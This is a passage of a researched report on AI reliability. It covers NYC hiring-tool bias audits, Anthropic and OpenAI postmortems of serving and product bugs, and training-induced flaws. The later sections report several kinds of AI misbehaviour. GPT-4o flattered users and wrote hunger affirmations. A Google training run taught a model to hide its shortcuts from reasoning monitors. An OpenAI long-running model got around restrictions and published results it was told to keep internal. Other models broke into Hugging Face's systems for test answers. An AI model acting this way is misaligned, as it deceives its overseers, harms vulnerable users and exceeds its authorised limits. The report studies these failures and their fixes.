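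Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but they are probably not typical. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination case, and the damages can far exceed the fine for not publishing. Employers with bad results therefore have a reason to keep them private or to decide that the law does not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit contains many ratios. The reports in the 2024 study had about 30 ratios each, and one or two of those can easily be low by chance, especially for small groups.

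A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool that selected 42 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men had another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.47 if the tool rejected them all and 1.02 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when they replaced the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group with the assumption that they had the same mix of groups as the rest.

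Some audits had little connection with real hiring. Employers may rely on data pooled from other companies with the same tool, so an audit may contain few or none of their own decisions. One type of test data consisted of applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show whether a tool is biased. For tools that score applicants, the law uses the share of each group that scores above the median, though an employer might interview only the top 10%. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list unreliable data and the impact ratios among the law's problems. Both work for Eticas, a firm that makes software for these audits, so criticism comes from within the industry as well as from academics and the law's opponents.

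There is no good evidence that the published audits led anyone to repair a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found newer reports from 2024 for 13 of 25 reports from 2023, but the reports gave no version numbers or other sign of whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio in the second year could mean a better tool or just different applicants. Most employers rent their tools and cannot retrain the models, and the law places no duties on the vendors. Employers could change the cutoff or stop using the tool, but they don't have to disclose in the public summary whether they did. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, named the companies that could change the software, and the follow-up repeated the same test.

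Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

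The law remains in effect, and the department now has more money and staff and a new research division. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. By contrast, the Trump administration is attacking the protection against hiring methods that disproportionately exclude a group without measuring what the job requires, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces this protection. Stricter enforcement by the city may produce more audits and more accurate ones, but any obligation to act on a low ratio has to come from discrimination law.

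## Case reports: faults in the software around a model

A bias audit can show that a system fails without showing which part caused the failure. The most detailed accounts of causes come from developers who fixed their own product and then published a postmortem, which describes the failure, its cause and the fix. A good postmortem explains how the fault caused the failure, gives a timeline, and identifies the test that should have caught the fault. Postmortems can't show how common such faults are, because companies mostly write them about failures that customers have already noticed. Outsiders also can't tell what the company left out.

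Anthropic published two detailed postmortems of problems with Claude, in September 2025 and April 2026. Both times, it traced the problems to the software and settings around the model, not to the model's weights.

### Three bugs in the servers

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate bugs.

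The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and the misrouted requests got worse answers. At first, only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to rise. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

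About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users could get poor answers throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own products until 16 September.

The second bug began on 25 August, when engineers installed a bad configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic restored the old configuration on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

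### How a fix exposed a deeper bug

The third bug goes back to an earlier repair. Before the serving software draws the next token, it finds the most probable candidates, a step called top-k. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token.

The cause was a rounding mismatch. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4301 and 0.4299 are tied in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, and the right one could be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

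In August 2025, they traced the mismatch to a compiler setting and rewrote the code to remove it. They also deleted the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding another bug. The software used a faster, approximate version of top-k, which should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. But it returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

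Suppose the shop's refund chatbot is about to state the deadline for returning a coat, and gives "30" a probability of 0.95, "60" a probability of 0.03 and "14" a probability of 0.02. If "30" drops out, the software must choose between the other two and will pick "60" three times in five.

This bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on the model Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users described problems that fitted the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows whether doing so fixed anything.

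Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact top-k, which was slightly less efficient. Engineers had found during the investigation that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow.

### Why the usual checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and gave the new version to a small group (a canary release). These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change its final answer to a benchmark question.

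Averages also hide rare faults. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of requests, and a bug that affects 0.8% of requests cuts success on those to 40%. The average falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points. At this success rate, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, roughly four times the fall. A developer comparing two versions would need about 246,000 questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

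If the same bug affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 6.4 points, or about five standard errors, which the 1,000-question test would detect. But the test would have to run during the hours when the bug was affecting that many requests, and take the same route through the servers as customers' requests. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly, but not continuously on the live system. A canary release can also miss a rare bug, because a small group of users produces very few failures.

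Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Engineers therefore lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

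Developers notice outright errors much sooner than a drop in answer quality, because software can count error messages automatically but can't easily tell a worse answer from a normal one. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. Claude Status' *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) puts the start at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted its first notice at 17:29.

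### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the answers less intelligent |
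| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | The software removed reasoning at every turn |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off between quality and speed. Claude generally gives better answers when it reasons for longer, and the effort setting controls how long it reasons. At high effort, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly worse but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. The loss in quality may have been larger on the hardest tasks, but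 Anthropic gives no breakdown by difficulty.

The second change did contain a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so at each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To make repeated requests cheaper, Anthropic caches a processed copy of the conversation and deletes it after a period of inactivity. After a session had been idle for an hour, the system would have to process the conversation again anyway, so removing the old reasoning first would save time and money.

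Claude Code should have deleted the earlier reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If Claude was halfway through changing ten files, it still had the record of its edits but not the reasons for them. Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also meant that the conversation no longer matched the stored copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

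The bug got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, automated verification, and the staff's own use of Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. It took them more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

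Idle sessions are ordinary for at least some customers, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short commentary with the same title as the postmortem, writes that he had 11 such sessions open and estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. His habits may be unusual, but a developer can check usage records to see how often people return to idle sessions, and test accordingly.

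### The prompt test and the newer reviewer

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new model, Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation. They also used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

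The postmortem doesn't give the size of that evaluation. With 1,000 questions and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two separate runs would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a three-point drop could be chance. Engineers who test many lines on many evaluations should also expect a few such drops by chance. The drop is more convincing because both models showed it. This was enough evidence to delete a sentence from a prompt, but it would be weak evidence for retraining a model.

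Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the second bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging because the bug arose from how several systems worked together, so a reviewer who reads only one of them could easily miss it. However, this was a single bug in changes that the engineers already knew were faulty, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the newer model raises on sound code.

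Developers are beginning to use models for other diagnoses too. In November 2026, OpenAI described coding agents that trace slowdowns in ChatGPT to their cause, and called fixing the slowdowns "the hard part". Slowdowns are easier to investigate than declines in quality because software can time every response.

### What the 2025 remedies covered

After the first incident, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken software, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and tools for investigating complaints faster without sacrificing privacy. Yet in 2026, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The early complaints again looked like normal variation, and users' detailed reports again provided the decisive clues.

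The 2025 faults were in the servers that run the model, while the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, which assembles the instructions and conversation history before sending them to the servers. A test that sends questions straight to the model bypasses Claude Code, so it cannot detect a bug there, however often it runs. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promises and still missed the 2026 faults. It says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that its servers were unaffected, which suggests that the earlier remedies may have helped there.

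Anthropic's 2026 promises apply more directly to the product customers use. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Engineers will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to its system prompt. If a change might reduce quality, they will release it gradually after a waiting period. Gradual release could help with the recurring problem of telling a fault from normal variation, because engineers can compare users who have the change with users who don't over the same days, but only if they measure the quality of answers in both groups.

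Neither postmortem gives success rates for customers' tasks before and after the repairs, so the evidence that the failures stopped is mostly the company's own statements. Returning to high effort also brought back the longer waits, and removing the length limit brought back the wordiness.

### Slow disclosure and possible gaps

Anthropic published its second postmortem on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change and three days after the last repair. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, says that during an incident developers value information most, including an acknowledgement that the company is investigating. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec: "a month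 to get this out is crummy". It also reports that some users felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full.

The company had announced the change in effort when it was made, but an early notice that users were having trouble would have been useful even before the company found the bug. Users who knew that others had the same trouble could have raised the effort setting or tried a new session, instead of looking for mistakes in their own prompts and code.

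The postmortem may also be incomplete. VentureBeat reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on 2 April. She argued that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower from February, before the first change listed in the postmortem, which dates from 4 March. Her figures for reasoning were estimates, and Anthropic's change to how Claude Code displays reasoning may have distorted them.

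In early April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, said he had read five sessions that a user had sent in. All the requests used high effort, but Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and said his team was investigating. The postmortem doesn't mention this problem, which may have turned out to be minor or a symptom of one of the three faults.

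InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The instruction that Anthropic withdrew does not contain the phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", so the user and Anthropic may both be right. InfoQ also quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but a description of how the bug worked cannot establish why the company wanted the change.

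### OpenAI's search for faults in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the company moved all its staff to the same set-up as its customers. Anthropic promised a similar step about six months later. OpenAI also improved the command for sending feedback so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware it had run on. It removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes.

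The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and accuracy fell as the number of summaries grew. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and reported equal performance across several of them.

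OpenAI's investigation was careful, and its engineers had no other duties, but they missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a Codex user who investigated for himself, traces a regression to version 0.43, which OpenAI had released on 1 October, a month before the findings came out. After a change intended to make Codex more secure, programs that Codex started could run with different settings from the user's own. No obvious error message appeared, and Fitch could reproduce the problem only in released versions and on computers set up in certain ways. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with a cause and measurements, and a fix followed the next day, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings.

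OpenAI disclosed its next set of faults faster. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Nine days later, the head of Codex listed three problems his team had found and fixed, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). One was a bad configuration on some servers, which gave measurably worse results. Another was an optional experiment in managing long conversations, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users and could make the model stop early or reply to old messages.

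The remaining problem involved "skills", reusable sets of instructions for particular tasks. Some skills written for earlier models now triggered too often or prevented Astra from checking its own work. These instructions could become faults without anyone editing them, because the model following them had changed.

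## Case reports: flaws introduced by training

Undoing a server or prompt change does not fix a flaw the model learned in training. OpenAI and Google described five such cases between May 2025 and October 2026. Most began with a reward signal that scored something the developers had not intended.

### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

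OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

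An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each raise that weight by seven percentage points would both pass if tested separately, at 32%, but together they raise it to 39%, which is over the threshold.

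The update did well on OpenAI's evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. However, none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same information that the new reward used, so it was not an independent check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

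OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback undid every change at once, so it could not show which of them had caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward.

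OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even if user trials look good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

### Did sycophancy fall?

OpenAI ended the episode by returning to the old GPT-4o, but that model was also sycophantic, though less so. Outsiders can test whether OpenAI's later models improved.

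*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in long conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded the replies. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

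The same study found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface, which most researchers use, as it did in ChatGPT. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same interface two months apart, the behaviour reversed completely. Published scores from other tests may therefore describe neither the product people use nor the model a company serves under the same name a few weeks later.

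OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. *PersistBench* (2026) tests this by giving models stored memories about a user. On the first attempt, GPT-4o gave a sycophantic answer in 69.5% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 36.0%. Over three attempts, GPT-4o gave at least one sycophantic answer in 88.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 59.0%.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that measures sycophancy and a likely side effect of reducing it. A simulated user put pressure on eight models over five messages, and another model judged whether the replies stuck to the evidence and acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the scenarios designed to test for sycophancy, while five of the eight models failed about half of them or more. Of the failures the judge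 cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them.

Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy to 3.1%, but replies that ignored or distorted the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in the scenarios that tested for them. A more carefully written prompt cut sycophancy to 8.2% without making the replies colder, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They point out that nobody has yet established a fix for sycophancy in training.

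OpenAI's newer models did better than GPT-4o in both direct comparisons, but the models differ in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the new launch rules in particular. The industry as a whole has not improved steadily. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was small but statistically reliable, and the newest generation did no better than the oldest.

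Companies do not seem to be making their models more sycophantic to please customers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy. In their experiment with 1,500 people, participants found a model instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. OpenAI's trial had suggested the opposite, perhaps because a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer rather than a judgement about whether the advice helped.

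### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

OpenAI's most complete diagnosis concerns a much less serious flaw. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation, from the first complaints to the discovery of the reward that caused the habit.

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, so the company did not find the cause then.

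With GPT-5.4, the creatures became even more common. OpenAI then split its figures by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Those shares imply that goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

That did not yet establish a fault in training, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the goblins by itself. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same mattered because a question about a fantasy game would bring up goblins in good and bad answers alike.

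One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by creatures would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If there were 21 independent datasets, a reward unaffected by creatures would produce a count of 16 or more about 1.3% of the time.

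The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward might have favoured their style and not the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the word and scoring the answer again. The effect on the model is much the same either way, because training makes everything in a highly rated answer more likely, including a word that contributed nothing to the score.

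OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers to people who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. It had applied the reward only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, but as goblin mentions increased in those examples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in examples without the prompt. Controlled experiments have found that behavior learned in narrow training can spread in a similar way. OpenAI's evidence that the goblin mentions spread is weaker than its evidence about the reward, because something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have been a better test.

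The habit could also pass from one stage of training to another, because OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning. If an answer earned a high score for its playful style and also mentioned a goblin, the next round of training could reinforce the goblin along with the style. The model would then mention goblins more often, and some of those answers could enter the next set of examples.

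### Why the goblins came back

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This would have removed about two thirds of the goblin mentions without changing the model, if former Nerdy users then saw them as rarely as everyone else. OpenAI's figures show a drop in mentions for GPT-5.4 Thinking at that point. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing creature words.

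These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. An earlier model had written these examples under the influence of the bad reward, so removing the reward could not fix them. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

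As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling GPT-5.5 to avoid the creatures. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and see the original behaviour.

The data filter also has limits. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering out every animal would delete useful examples, but filtering only known words would miss any new words the model started to overuse. The published figures stop at GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether the fix worked on a model trained entirely after it.

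### Google's misapplied penalty

A reward can also cause a flaw that makes other flaws harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. Penalizing that reasoning during training can hide the cheating from them.

This happened at Google, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of it:

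- Language about shortcuts in the reasoning became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. As a rough calculation from the last two figures, if there were 100 shortcuts at the start, the model left 11 unmentioned. With 26% more shortcuts at the end, it would leave about 46 of 126 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. If the features Google counted are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, most of the 61% fall must reflect the model writing less about each shortcut.

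For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the grader was not shown the reasoning, and language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made a related mistake while training models that it released. During some of the reinforcement learning, the models that graded answers also had access to the reasoning behind them. OpenAI discovered this by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on records of past training. It then investigated whether the exposure had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

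OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an outside safety group, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning. The review describes two main pieces of evidence. First, graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two versions of the grader without the reasoning agreed with each other. Second, a general measure of how well the reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

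Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model's reasoning revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, 15 attempts in a million would be affected (the review gives a figure ten times too high). The average score would hardly change, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning.

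Redwood Research thought this kind of suppression was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of about 3%. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately scored reasoning, and these did not change the properties it measured. Nearly all of the experiments had more affected examples than any of the released models. They do not settle the question, because a model might learn to hide a rare remark faster than it learns to change those properties.

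The two companies' results are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts that the model described openly in its reasoning, so the model could raise its score by leaving them out of the reasoning. OpenAI's graders apparently gave much the same score whether or not they saw the reasoning, so the model had little to gain from changing it. Google also measured the specific behaviour being penalised, while OpenAI relied mainly on a general score. Differences between the models may also matter, since Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

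Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. Graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, more than five times the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's earlier critique, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, states its main complaint in its title, but acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning to argue that its models were safe.

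### A model trained to keep going

The last case involves a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. It was good at this, and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. But during limited use inside the company in 2026, it did things that its users had not authorised. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, it was told to share its results only within the company, but it published them because instructions that came with the task called for publication.

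OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that they were not designed for such long tasks, in which every step can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads somewhere that nobody would approve. Because few people had access and the company was monitoring them, it could pause the model before releasing it more widely. It then made four changes:

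- It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Further training to remember them kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer, which is some evidence that forgetting contributed to the problem, though OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main cause. He argues that the model put finishing the task ahead of its instructions, and that the new safeguards mostly catch its attempts without removing the tendency to make them.

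Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This mainly tested the monitor, and the model still attempted unwanted actions.

The replay was imperfect in other ways. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action, because of randomness and because the replay could not recreate each situation exactly. The situations also came from the incidents that had shaped the repair, so they were not a held-out test. Even with no misses in 20 independent cases, the true share of misses could still have been as high as 14%.

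After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access. Over the next several weeks, up to 20 July 2026, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed. It does not say how many tasks the model did in that time, so readers can't calculate how rare such failures had become.

### A missing link to the written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already had rules that covered the publication incident. It puts explicit instructions from the people in charge above instructions that come with a task, and it tells a model to ask before doing something costly or irreversible when its orders are unclear. The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), written by an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, notes that OpenAI's report never mentions the Model Spec. In safety-critical engineering, an investigator would normally ask which requirement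 the system broke and why no test of that requirement caught it.

The blog then looked for those tests in OpenAI's public evaluations of the Model Spec. The general rule about whose instructions take priority, which is clear, had 47 test prompts. Three clauses that are harder to apply had none: the one on authority that a user passes on to outside instructions, and the two on asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI also has internal evaluations for models that act on their own, and these may cover the missing clauses.

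The blog proposes listing the kinds of situation that could cause a conflict and testing all of them. Instructions might come from the person in charge, from the task or from unrelated material. The action might be reversible or not, and the conflict might arise early, midway or late. These distinctions alone give 18 combinations. OpenAI could train the model on some examples of each and test it on others, which would show whether the fix works beyond the original incidents. According to the blog, however, this would not stop a model that was trying to defeat the tests.

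A second incident suggests the problem went beyond that one report. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a security test. Willison (2026) points to a later timeline in which OpenAI says it began training an experimental model on 7 May. He suspects the incident happened because the model was still in training, when a reward for correct answers could encourage it to get them by any means.

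OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the security test and switched off some of its usual protections, so their behavior does not show that the repair of the long-running model failed. But those models also went past the limits of a task to complete it, and a monitor for one model cannot correct a training reward that encourages the same tendency in another.

### Who noticed, and what lasted

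| Case | Who noticed | Evidence for the cause | Result of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Users and OpenAI, within days of release | The rollback points to the update as a whole, not to one change | Newer OpenAI models do better in outside tests but are still sycophantic |
| Goblins | Users and staff, over several months | Scores for answers to the same task, with and without the words | GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had already begun |
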